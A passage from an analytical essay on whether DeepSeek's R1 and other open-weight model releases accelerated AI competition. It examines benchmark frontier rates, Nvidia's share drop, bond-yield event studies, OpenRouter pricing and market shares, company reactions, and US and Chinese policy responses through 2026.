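The frontier did not speed up quickly after LLaMA and Llama 2. GPT-4 launched eleven days after the LLaMA leak and kept the record for 352 days, longer than any model since. From its launch to that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, the record rose by only 4 points. Cloutier and colleagues attribute this partly to OpenAI designing GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o to be cheaper and faster than GPT-4, not smarter. The index does not cover models from before 2023, so it cannot be used to compare the pace before and after LLaMA.

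R1 is easier to test because there are records on both sides of it. The following rates come from the scores and release dates in Epoch's July 2026 table:

| From | To | Rise in points | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 14 March 2023 (125.8) | o1, 17 December 2024 (142.7) | 16.9 | 9.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, 9 April 2024 (127.6) | o1, 17 December 2024 (142.7) | 15.2 | 22.0 |
| o1, 17 December 2024 (142.7) | GPT-5.2 Pro, 11 December 2025 (154.7) | 12.0 | 12.2 |
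| GPT-5.2 Pro, 11 December 2025 (154.7) | GPT-5.5 Pro, 23 April 2026 (161.3) | 6.6 | 18.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, 11 December 2025 (154.7) | GPT-5.5 Pro, still the record on 9 June 2026 (161.3) | 6.6 | 13.3 |

If the rate before o1 is measured from GPT-4 Turbo, progress seems to have slowed sharply after o1, from 22 points a year to about 12. If it is measured from GPT-4, progress seems to have sped up, from 9.6 points a year to about 12. The rate from GPT-4 Turbo is unusually high because that period contains little besides the arrival of reasoning models. The period from GPT-4 also includes the year in which nobody beat GPT-4, which lowers its rate.

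The last two rows show the same problem with the end date. The pace in 2026 looks much faster than in 2025 if the measurement stops on the day OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, but only a little faster if it continues for another seven weeks, during which no model beat that model's record. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came within 0.3 points of it on 9 June.

Comparing equal periods before and after R1's release is fairer, but the result depends on how long the periods are. The record rose 16.9 points in the year before R1 and 12.0 in the year after. Over sixteen months, it rose 16.9 points before R1 and 18.6 after.

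Fitting a straight line uses more of the data and depends less on two particular models. A line through thirteen of the records from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 Pro rises by about 15 points a year, compared with about 13 for a line through only the ten records from o1 onwards. These fits don't support the idea that progress accelerated after R1, and the difference between them is too small to be good evidence of a slowdown.

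Companies started releasing models more often. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that the average time between releases from the leading closed developers fell from 213 days in the first era they define to 120 in the second and 51 in the third. In Epoch's data, the median record since GPT-4 has lasted about seven weeks. This could make the race feel faster to the people in it, and it leaves less time to test each model before the next one. But frequent releases are not evidence that capability grew faster, because a company can release the same year's progress in six small steps instead of two large ones.

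The frequent changes of leader also began almost a year before R1, when Anthropic ended GPT-4's long lead with Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. Three companies with closed models then held the record in turn. The closest competition for first place was between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

Even a real effect of R1 might be too small to see. Suppose it raised the pace from 12 points a year to 14. After a year the record would be 2 points higher, but Epoch's interval for GPT-5.2 Pro alone is 9 points wide. Epoch AI explains that it refits the whole index whenever it adds results, which also changes the scores a little. In October 2025, o1's score was 140.6, about 2 points lower than in the later table.

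Any effect would also have taken time to appear. OpenAI had announced o3 before R1 came out, so o3's record in April 2025 is weak evidence of how OpenAI responded to R1. Later models are a better test, but by then companies also had more chips, more money and more experience with reasoning models.

The index therefore shows no speed-up after R1, but it cannot show what would have happened if DeepSeek had kept the model to itself. The first reasoning models brought a large gain that companies could not simply repeat, so progress might have slowed more without R1. It might also have continued at the same pace, because the leading companies already had their own reasoning models and were competing with one another.

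## How investors and rival firms reacted

Some of the responses of investors and rival companies to the releases can be seen in share prices, price lists and new products. A release caused a reaction if the reaction would not have happened without it, and hastened the reaction if it would otherwise have happened later. If the reaction would have happened at about the same time anyway, its timing was a coincidence.

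### The fall in share prices

On Monday 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, Nvidia's shares fell by almost 17%. Björkegren cites a press report that put the loss at $589 billion. According to Fortune's newsletter the next day, it was the largest one-day loss of value by any company in American history. Broadcom, another chip designer, and TSMC, a leading chip manufacturer, also fell by more than 10%. So did Oracle, a main investor in Stargate, a newly announced $500 billion plan for AI infrastructure. Nvidia's shares later recovered.

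DeepSeek's success almost certainly caused the fall, but the openness of its models may have mattered little. Kahn (2025), in *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout*, explained that investors had begun to question how many chips AI companies would need, because DeepSeek's models seemed to rival the best American ones despite much cheaper training. A closed R1 with the same reported costs could have caused similar alarm, though the open weights did make DeepSeek's quality claims easier to check.

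Some investors probably also misunderstood the cost. Fortune's newsletter said DeepSeek's new model cost less than $6 million and compared that with the cost of o1, but the figure is close to the cost of training V3 alone. Kahn added that many researchers doubted DeepSeek's account of how few chips it had used. V3 had also been public for a month by then, so investors were reacting partly to information that was already available.

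The fall in Nvidia's share price is poor evidence that R1 intensified the race. Investors who expected R1 to cause a surge in spending on chips had a reason to buy shares in Nvidia, the main supplier. The price fell instead, which suggests that investors, on balance, expected less spending.

Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, and Pat Gelsinger, the former head of Intel, argued on the same day that cheaper AI would increase the demand for computing. Nadella cited the Jevons paradox, a nineteenth-century economist's observation that people often use more of a resource in total after they learn to use it more efficiently.

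Whether this happens depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly use responds to price. Suppose a new method halves both the chips needed for each answer and the price of the answer. With an elasticity of 0.5, customers ask for about 41% more answers, so demand for chips falls by 29%. With an elasticity of 1, they ask for twice as many answers, and demand for chips stays the same. Demand for chips rises only if the elasticity is above 1. At 2, customers ask for four times as many answers, and demand for chips doubles.

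Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, estimated the price elasticity of demand from daily price differences between companies that host the same model, and found values just above 1. Some of that response to price comes from customers switching between hosts, so the market-wide elasticity is probably lower. The researchers concluded that the Jevons paradox was unlikely to operate in the short run.

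*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens, compared different models instead and found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7% more use. This is a weaker test, because the expensive models are often better. Neither estimate covers the long run, when companies can invent products that depend on cheap AI.

### Spending on chips and data centres

AI companies kept buying chips. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) cites an estimate that capital spending on AI infrastructure would reach $520 billion in 2025, more than 1% of the American economy. The investors who sold Nvidia on 27 January because they expected demand for chips to collapse were wrong, at least about that year.

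Crediting R1 with this spending would be a mistake. Stargate's backers had announced their plan before the fall. Kahn mentions that Elon Musk's xAI had already built a computing cluster with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Meta was buying chips on a large scale more than a year before R1.

The spending boom therefore mostly coincided with R1 rather than resulting from it. R1 might have made the boom larger, by convincing some companies that they had to hurry, or smaller, by convincing others that they could manage with less. An effect of a few billion dollars would not be visible in a total of $520 billion.

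### Bond yields around 47 releases

A single day's trading can reflect many kinds of news. In an event study, a researcher measures how a price moved around each of many similar events, removes the usual trend and looks for a common pattern.

Björkegren tracked the yields of American bonds around 47 model releases from late 2022 to 2025, 23 of them open and 24 closed. A bond's yield is the annual return to someone who buys it at today's price and keeps it until the borrower repays it. He followed yields from 15 business days before each release to 15 days after it, because news can leak early and investors may need time to understand a model.

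If yields usually rise by 0.2 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) a day, and they rise by 16 basis points over the 31 days around a release, the trend accounts for about 6 of them. The other 10 or so might be related to the release. The periods around different releases often overlap, so Björkegren estimated all the effects together, assuming that the effects of two nearby releases add up.

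In the simplest version of the study, which takes the median change, long-term government yields rose by roughly 10 basis points around open releases and fell by about as much around closed ones. The fuller version gave these changes for 30-year bonds:

| Type of release | Ordinary government bonds | Inflation-protected government bonds |
|---|---|---|
| Open | +11 to +15 basis points | +7 to +9 basis points |
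| Closed | −13 to −18 basis points | −7 to −10 basis points |
| Difference | 27 to 30 basis points | 15 to 18 basis points |

For ordinary bonds, a difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if open and closed releases had the same effect. The rise around open releases is less certain on its own, and in some of Björkegren's checks it was hard to tell apart from the usual trend.

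Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi had earlier found that yields fell around a set of mostly closed releases. They linked yields to what people expect from AI. Someone who expects to be very rich, or expects a catastrophe, has less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer higher interest. On this reading, open releases made investors think extreme outcomes or fast growth more likely, and closed releases made them think these less likely.

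Björkegren offers this as one explanation among several. Open models might also encourage many ordinary companies to borrow for their own AI systems, which would raise yields too. He says the pattern could also be consistent with markets responding to a "race" between open and closed systems, but bond yields do not measure how fast a laboratory works or how carefully it tests a model.

The study is evidence of cause and effect only if release dates are unrelated to other things that move yields. Companies choose those dates, and the sample is only a few dozen releases. Open models also differ from closed ones in other ways. Björkegren checked whether a model's quality, its distance from the frontier or its country of origin could explain the pattern, and none consistently did. No single release, including R1, drove the result.

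He also found that forecasts on Metaculus, a website where people predict future events, of when the first general AI system would arrive shifted similarly around open and closed releases. This finding matters more for compressed timelines, because the forecasts should have moved differently if forecasters had thought that open releases brought advanced AI much closer than closed ones did.

The evidence from share prices is weak. In 2023 and 2024, shares in Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Google and Amazon all did worse around open releases than around closed ones, which is consistent with investors seeing free models as a threat to these companies. When Björkegren included the 2025 releases, the difference became slightly positive for Google and Amazon. Many of the estimates were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. In *AI Premium*, Borri, Tsyvinski and Liu (2026) found a market premium linked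 to some kinds of AI use but not to open-weight use, which also gives little reason to think that shareholders cared much about openness in itself.

### Prices and revenue

Open releases had a clearer effect on prices. Any company with enough graphics processors can download an open model and sell access to it, so several sellers compete to offer the same product. Demirer and colleagues studied data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can buy access to hundreds of models through one connection. The number of companies hosting models there rose from 27 in November 2024 to 90 in December 2025, mostly because new companies began hosting open models. Fourteen open models each had at least ten sellers, while most closed models had only one.

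The researchers compared prices after adjusting for measured ability, the amount of text a model can handle and some other features. They estimated that being open changed the logarithm of a model's price by about −2, which multiplies the price by e⁻², or 0.135. An open model thus cost about 87% less than a comparable closed one. In a 2026 version of the work, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis still put the difference at about 90%.

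DeepSeek has to compete with other sellers of its own models. In July 2026 it charged $0.28 per million tokens for V4 Flash, according to Hindustan Times, while the cheapest outside host charged $0.18. That host could undercut DeepSeek because the model's weights were open. Otherwise, it would have needed DeepSeek's permission to sell the model.

In two years, the price of using a model as good as GPT-4 fell to about a thousandth of what it had been. Open releases, better chips and more efficient models all contributed, but the figure does not show how much of the drop came from each.

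Closed developers rarely cut the prices of their existing models in response. Demirer and colleagues found that most closed models kept their launch price for as long as they were on sale. Weighted by use, prices changed in 10.5% of weekly observations for open models and 0.9% for closed models. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet a month after R1, and later released Claude 4 Sonnet at nearly the same price. Buyers still got more for their money with each new version, but there was no general price war between R1 and the leading closed models like the one V2 had set off in China.

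Closed developers could afford this because most customers stayed with them. On average, Nagle and Yue found, closed models handled 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter at about six times the price of open ones. With those two numbers, their share of revenue is:

(0.8 × 6) ÷ (0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 1) = 96%

This agrees with the researchers' direct finding of more than 95%. They calculated that customers across the market could have saved about $24.8 billion in 2025 by switching whenever an open model was both cheaper and better on benchmarks. That estimate is rough because OpenRouter handles less than 1% of the market. Customers may also have had good reasons to stay, such as switching costs, trust in the seller or qualities that benchmarks do not measure.

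These figures limit how far Taylor's model applies to 2025. It assumes that customers pay only for a closed model's advantage over the free one, but they paid six times as much for closed models with a benchmark advantage of about 10%. Open releases took too little revenue from closed developers to remove the incentive to race. Because those developers still had nearly all the revenue, it is also hard to argue that fear of losing it forced them to race much harder.

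Market shares also suggest that closed developers faced more competition from one another than from open models. Open models rose from about 25% of OpenRouter's tokens in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December as customers adopted closed models from xAI. Demirer and colleagues, who report these figures, put the open share consistently below 30% elsewhere in the same paper, so the size of the peak is uncertain. Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the largest share of the marketplace at some point in the year, while DeepSeek's share peaked at 20%.

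### The shift towards Chinese models in 2026

Customers of the model marketplace OpenRouter shifted towards Chinese models in 2026. These models averaged 11% of its traffic in 2025 and more than 30% in every week from 8 February 2026, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*, which relays a CNBC report. Journal du Net's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques* (2026) reports that they took a lasting lead over American models around 19 March and handled almost two thirds of the traffic in July. The five most popular models that month were all Chinese and open-weight, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*.

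Low prices explain more of this growth than free offers do, because free Chinese models accounted for only about 10% of the traffic in Journal du Net's analysis. Hindustan Times cites tests in which an average task cost $0.04 with DeepSeek's best model and $2.75 with Anthropic's Claude Fable. The start-up Lindy moved all of its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, and its chief executive told CNBC that the change saved millions. But price was not the only attraction. DeepSeek led the ranking in October although it had sharply raised the prices of its newest flagship models in August, according to *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

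The newest figures look even more one-sided. OpenRouter handled 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Chinese models processed 111 trillion of these and American models 19 trillion, but the two national totals cover only the nine most popular models and leave out about 80 trillion tokens.

Use of American models grew. The three in the top nine now processed more than twice as many tokens a week as the whole marketplace had a year earlier, when the weekly total was 7.2 trillion. Chinese developers mostly won new work rather than taking existing work from American developers.

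OpenRouter's users are also disproportionately start-ups and programmers, and its figures exclude people who use ChatGPT and companies that buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. OpenAI's models have never led its monthly ranking, probably because customers get them elsewhere.

Open-weight models can handle a large share of tokens and still earn a small share of revenue. Tunguz, an investor and technology blogger, calculated in June 2026 that open-weight models handled 69.1% of the OpenRouter tokens he could classify as open or closed. If closed models still cost six times as much, their 30.9% of tokens would earn about 73% of revenue. That is well below their 96% share in 2025, so open models may now put pressure on closed developers' income. *State of AI* describes customers using open models for large amounts of routine work and paying more for closed models when the work is valuable.

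It is unclear how much of this shift was due to R1. DeepSeek was only seventh on OpenRouter in March 2026 and rose to first in June, after it released V4. Customers were choosing new models on price and quality. R1 probably hastened the shift by making DeepSeek famous and giving other Chinese developers a method to build on, but it was not the only cause.

### What Google, OpenAI and Meta did

In May 2023, two months after the LLaMA leak, an internal Google memo leaked. Nagle and Yue quote its title, "We Have No Moat, and Neither Does OpenAI", and its warning that open models were "quietly eating our lunch". A business's moat is its lasting protection against competitors. The memo argued that others could soon copy what closed developers had built.

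LLaMA and the models built from it are the most likely cause of that worry. The memo was an internal document, not a company decision, and Google kept its stronger Gemini models closed while releasing the Gemma family of open models. The memo's forecast fits the 2025 figures poorly, since closed developers still earned almost all of the revenue on OpenRouter, but it fits the 2026 figures somewhat better.

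OpenAI had kept its main language models closed since GPT-3. In August 2025 it released gpt-oss, two models with downloadable weights, along with GPT-5, which was closed. Competition from open developers is the most plausible reason for gpt-oss, because OpenAI had little to gain from giving models away until customers had good open alternatives. R1 was the most famous of those alternatives, but Llama and Qwen were also popular, so R1 more likely sped up the decision than caused it.

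The effect on the frontier was probably small. OpenAI kept its best system closed, as Mladenovic and colleagues' model predicts, and used a separate, weaker product to compete with open developers. Such a release can narrow the gaps between followers, but it gives them little help in overtaking OpenAI.

DeepSeek did not prompt OpenAI's next reasoning models, because OpenAI had announced o3 a month before R1 came out. At most, R1 could have brought a launch forward by weeks, without speeding up the development of the models themselves. The quick succession of reasoning models in early 2025 therefore mostly coincided with R1 rather than resulting from it.

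R1's release reportedly led Meta to set up teams to study how DeepSeek had built its models so cheaply. Llama 4 followed in the spring, but Meta had released a new generation of Llama every year and would surely have released another without DeepSeek. Meta could also copy DeepSeek's efficient methods without changing its launch date or spending less on chips.

Fortune's newsletter collected predictions the day after the market fell. William Falcon, head of the software company Lightning AI, could imagine companies no longer using OpenAI at scale if DeepSeek's models proved capable and cheap. Vaibhav Srivastav of Hugging Face thought the lasting advantage lay in applications built around the models, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were not in deep trouble. Events in the first year supported Srivastav's view. Lindy's switch is closer to what Falcon expected, but one start-up's decision is weak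 evidence about large companies.

Axios describes American companies as scrambling in July 2026 to fight back against Chinese open models. Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released an open-weight model that month. SpaceXAI published the software behind its coding agent, and Nvidia was expanding its own family of open models, Nemotron.

This was less of a reaction than the timing suggests. All of it appeared in the same report as Moonshot's Kimi K3, but a language model takes more than a week to develop. Nvidia also has its own reason to give models away, since people need chips to run them. The success of Chinese open models since R1 might have encouraged these companies to release their models openly, but it is unlikely to be their only motive.

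### Why Chinese rivals published their weights

DeepSeek's Chinese competitors might have released open models because R1 made openness look like a winning strategy. This cannot fully explain Alibaba's releases, since the company had published the weights of Qwen models well before R1. The explanation is more plausible for companies that became prominent in open models later, such as Moonshot, Tencent and Xiaomi, because they had seen a little-known company win worldwide attention by releasing an open model.

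The strategy has led more developers to build on Chinese models. According to *The ATOM Report* (2026), the share of new fine-tunes and other adaptations based on Chinese models rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026. The share based on European models fell from a peak of 58% to 4%. Among open models on OpenRouter, the Chinese share of tokens rose from 2.8% to more than 70% in 14 months.

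Chinese companies also had reasons for openness that did not depend on DeepSeek's example. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, used data from Hugging Face to estimate what developers gain from openness. In their statistical model, developers first choose how open to make an AI model, and other companies then decide which one to build applications on. The immediate benefits covered less than half of the immediate costs, so developers must have expected most of the gain to come later.

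A company that thinks this way could decide to publish its weights even without R1. But R1 was evidence that the later gain was real, at least in reputation, which would have made the decision easier to defend. The turn to open weights in China is therefore the change that R1 most plausibly hastened across a whole group of companies. The turn brought competitors closer together, because each release gave the other companies something to learn from.

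### Safety testing

None of these reactions shows that a developer reduced its safety work. Showing that would require evidence that a developer changed its testing because of an open release.

Press reports in April 2025 said that OpenAI had shortened the time it allowed for safety tests. R1 had come out three months earlier, but the reports, even if accurate, do not establish that it caused the change. OpenAI was also competing with Google, Anthropic and xAI, all of which had strong closed models and were taking customers from one another. Without a message or a witness connecting the decision to R1, no one outside OpenAI can tell whether the release contributed to it.

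The revenue figures also make a link to open releases less likely in that period. A company is most tempted to skip a test when a delay would lose it customers. In 2025, most OpenRouter customers stayed with closed models even when a cheaper open one did better on benchmarks, so a closed competitor with a stronger model was probably a greater threat than an open release. This evidence is indirect, because executives may have feared losses that never came and OpenRouter's customers are a small part of OpenAI's.

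For three weeks in 2026, Claude Fable was unavailable worldwide because the American government tried to restrict it to American citizens. Hindustan Times reports that the interruption made many companies examine how much they depended on one developer and encouraged them to experiment with open-weight models. No single host can be forced to switch off every copy of an open-weight model, so customers who want reliable access have a reason to prefer one.

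The interruption was the government's decision, not a safety test by Anthropic, but customers would have the same reason to look elsewhere if a developer withdrew a model to fix a dangerous fault. With good open alternatives available, the developer would lose more business from such a pause than in 2023, when anyone who gave up GPT-4 had to accept a much weaker model. Closed alternatives have the same effect, and there were several in 2026.

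Open models could also weaken a closed developer's case for refusing dangerous requests. If anyone can already download a model that helps with such a request, the developer might argue that refusing it protects nobody and only annoys customers. That argument fails when the closed model is much more capable than the open one, but it becomes more tempting as the gap in dangerous skills shrinks.

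## How governments reacted

Government reactions to the releases are easier to trace than company reactions because governments usually give reasons for their actions. American officials had decided on some measures against Chinese AI before R1 came out. They justified others by naming DeepSeek, and took several more later without mentioning it. People often describe these measures as a response to DeepSeek.

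| Date | Measure or event | Link to R1 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China | Earlier |
| 30 July 2024 | A Commerce Department agency advises against restricting open weights for now | Earlier |
| 13 January 2025 | The United States announces worldwide limits on chip exports, the "diffusion rule" | Earlier |
| 20 January 2025 | Premier Li Qiang consults Liang Wenfeng and others | Same day as the release |
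| 21 January 2025 | Trump presents Stargate | Planned earlier |
| 27 January 2025 | Trump calls DeepSeek's release a "wake-up call" | Stated |
| 29 January 2025 | Senator Hawley introduces a bill to cut AI ties with China | Stated |
| From late January 2025 | Several governments ban DeepSeek on official devices | Stated |
| 17 February 2025 | Xi Jinping meets private entrepreneurs, including Liang | None stated |
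| 9 April 2025 | The American government tells Nvidia it needs a licence to sell H20 chips to China | None stated |
| 16 April 2025 | A House committee publishes a report on DeepSeek | Stated |
| 23 July 2025 | The White House publishes its AI Action Plan | None stated |

### Decisions that came before R1

The US export controls of October 2022 required a licence to sell China the most advanced AI chips and some of the equipment for making them. Nvidia then designed weaker chips for Chinese customers, including the H800 that DeepSeek used to train R1. The US government extended the controls to the H800 in October 2023.

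In the United States, President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required the Commerce Department to study models whose weights are widely available. By then LLaMA had leaked, two senators had complained about it, and Llama 2 had been out for three months, so Meta's releases probably helped raise the issue. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration published its findings a week after Meta released Llama 3.1 405B. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions, and advised the government to monitor open models and be ready to act if they became more dangerous.

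The diffusion rule gave different groups of countries different access to American AI chips. It also required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but exempted open weights. The Trump administration scrapped the rule in May 2025, just before companies had to comply. OpenAI and its partners had started building Stargate in Texas before R1 came out, so the project was not a response to R1, even though Trump presented it a day after R1's release.

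### Measures that named DeepSeek

On 27 January 2025, the day Nvidia's shares fell, Trump said that DeepSeek's release "should be a wake-up call for our industries". He also welcomed the prospect of cheaper AI, so he sounded less alarmed than that phrase alone suggests.

Two days later, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban AI technology trade and joint research with China, as well as American investment in Chinese AI. Congress did not pass it, and the administration was still debating milder measures in the summer of 2026.

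Texas, NASA, Australia, Taiwan and several South Korean ministries barred staff from using DeepSeek on official equipment, mainly because they were worried about its app, which sends users' data to servers in China. They would have had the same reason to act if R1's weights had been closed and the app equally popular, since a downloaded copy of R1 can run on an office's own computer without sending anything to DeepSeek.

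The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party linked R1 to wider policy in an April 2025 report. According to CyberScoop, the committee urged the government to tighten export controls and also prepare for the possibility that they fail. It thought it highly likely that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation. *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, a paper from the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group close to Trump, dates wide awareness of distillation attacks to R1's release. R1 may therefore have done more to draw political attention to copying than to change any particular rule.

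### Stated reasons and real ones

The motive for restricting the H20, another chip that Nvidia had weakened for the Chinese market, is hard to infer. The government told Nvidia that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. But in January, the leaders of the House Select Committee had cited DeepSeek when they asked the White House to consider restricting the H20. R1 could have influenced the decision even though the official reason did not mention it.

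R1's effect on policy is also easy to overstate, because politicians had reason to link measures they already wanted to DeepSeek while it was in the news. Hawley had long criticized economic ties with China, so his bill is weak evidence that R1 changed his mind.

The U.S. government also considered a measure that it did not adopt. According to an Axios report relayed in *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), the Commerce Department examined in 2025 whether to put several Chinese AI laboratories on its Entity List, which would require American companies to get a licence to supply them. R1 may have prompted such discussions, but a record of published decisions leaves them out.

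The administration's later decisions make it harder to argue that R1 led Washington to steadily tighten controls on China's access to computing power. It allowed sales of the H20 again in July 2025. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), it agreed in December to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a much stronger chip, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, although none had shipped.

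### Beijing's response

Premier Li Qiang invited Liang to a meeting on the government's annual work report, held on the day DeepSeek released R1. Officials must have chosen the guests beforehand, so the invitation could not have been a reaction to R1's success. Li's government may have already noticed V3 or DeepSeek's role in the 2024 price war.

Xi's symposium, held four weeks after R1's release, is more likely to have been a reaction to it. Liang sat among the heads of far larger companies, such as Huawei and Alibaba, most plausibly because of R1. However, the meeting was about the private sector as a whole, and Xi had held a similar one in 2018. Liang's invitation shows that Beijing wanted to honour him, but not that it changed its AI policy because of him.

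China's government set a goal in 2017 of leading the world in AI by 2030, and its 2021 five-year plan already supported open-source software. According to a joint report that the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published with the Select Committee in November, China's State Council has explicitly ordered that an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence" be built. The committees consider open releases a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology.

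That may describe current policy fairly well, but it doesn't explain well how the releases began. Liang gave his own reasons for openness in 2024, before he was famous. The committees also mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, which would mean its support for openness has limits.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

American officials took open weights much more seriously in 2026. In April, the White House accused China of industrial-scale distillation, as MeriTalk reported. A week later, two House committee chairmen opened an investigation. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) named DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax. Moonshot presented Kimi K3 in mid-July and promised to publish its weights on 27 July.

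On 21 July the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, raised the possibility of sanctions. *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026) quotes him as saying that "open source is not open season on American IP". The next day Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot on X of distilling Anthropic's Fable to develop K3. According to AFP's *White House accuses China’s Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*, he also claimed that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips and used others in Thailand.

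Some experts doubted that Fable could be the main source of K3's abilities because the two models came out so close together. That doubt is weaker for post-training, the later stage in which developers refine a model for particular tasks. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution explained in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that distillation mostly helps at this stage. Moonshot could have built the base model without Fable's answers and then used them in post-training. That would not make K3 a copy of Fable, and Moonshot attributes the improvement to changes in the model's architecture.

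According to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, five people told The New York Times that officials had considered options including sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese developers of open models. Blacklisting has limits, since the Commerce Department put Zhipu on the Entity List days before R1's release and Zhipu still went on to publish some of the strongest open models.

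On 17 July, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, argued that Washington need not ban Chinese models, according to LeMagIT's *Défense de l’IA open weight*. He said every agency could instead issue informal guidance that created enough legal uncertainty to make regulated companies avoid them.

### The letter of July 2026

American companies that depend on open models quickly objected. *Cui Bono*, a newsletter article on the dispute, describes two letters. In the first, which the article dates to 22 July, a trade association wrote to the White House on behalf of 179 start-ups and defended their access to foreign open models as a matter of commercial survival.

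Two days after Kratsios accused Moonshot of using distillation to steal, 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". They asked the government to support American open models and avoid premature restrictions. *Major tech firms urge US to embrace open weight models* (Ergocun, 2026) reports that they accepted that open weights carry distinct risks, but argued that outside researchers can find faults in open systems and that relying only on closed ones creates single points of failure. They also defended distillation as a legitimate technique.

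The signatories had commercial interests in the outcome. Microsoft, for example, rents out access to open models on its cloud. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, told the New York Times that the dispute was mostly about money and market power. His point applies to both sides, since OpenAI and Anthropic were losing business to cheaper Chinese models. These motives are a reason to give little weight to the number of signatures, which passed 270 within two weeks, though they do not make either side's arguments wrong.

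OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not sign at first, as Constantin (2026) noted that day in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*. OpenAI and Google signed soon afterwards, leaving Anthropic as the only large American developer of language models outside the coalition.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He wanted tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. The New York Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. Both could be true, because a company can oppose a general ban on open weights and still want the government to block particular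 Chinese models.

### What Washington restricted

After the companies protested, the administration backed away from sanctions and bans, at least temporarily, and turned to making American models more competitive. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that as of mid-October the government had not put any Chinese developer of open models on the Entity List over distillation. The lobbying may have influenced this decision less than its timing suggests, because Trump was also preparing to receive Xi in September and people in the industry had expected no harsh measures before the visit.

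The US government has been slow to help American open models. Representative Gabe Evans's Open-Source AI Leadership Act would have the Commerce Department look for obstacles to their use and publish comparisons with models from hostile countries. A House subcommittee passed the bill on 1 September, sending it to the full committee (Rep. Gabe Evans, 2026). The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. In August, the White House left open-weight AI off a list of 15 critical technologies, as Stan (2026) noted in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*.

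The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes giving American laboratories the exemption from competition law that they want so that they can work together against security threats and distillation. In return, they would have to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent tests. This would give American businesses an alternative to Chinese models, but developers in other countries could also build on each release.

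On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule restricting overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing to companies headquartered in China. Chinese developers had used such centres to train models on chips they could not legally import. Data centres that already provide the service may need permission to continue after 17 February 2027.

Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from about six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing, according to a source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Zhipu was already late with its next flagship, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation. If these forecasts are right, the American response to Chinese progress will widen the gap between the countries. The success of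 open Chinese models may have helped bring about the rule, but so did a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

### A new example for an old rivalry

American officials spoke of AI as a national contest long before R1. In September 2022, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. In November 2024, two months before R1's release, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended developing AGI through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

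The foreword to the House committees' report of November 2026 compares the newest models with equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which a House committee had called a threat to American networks in 2012, and with drones from the Chinese company DJI. The chairmen argue that in each case a cheap and useful Chinese product spread through the American economy before Washington acted. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, found the report vague about the security risks of using the models but approved of its advice to build an American alternative.

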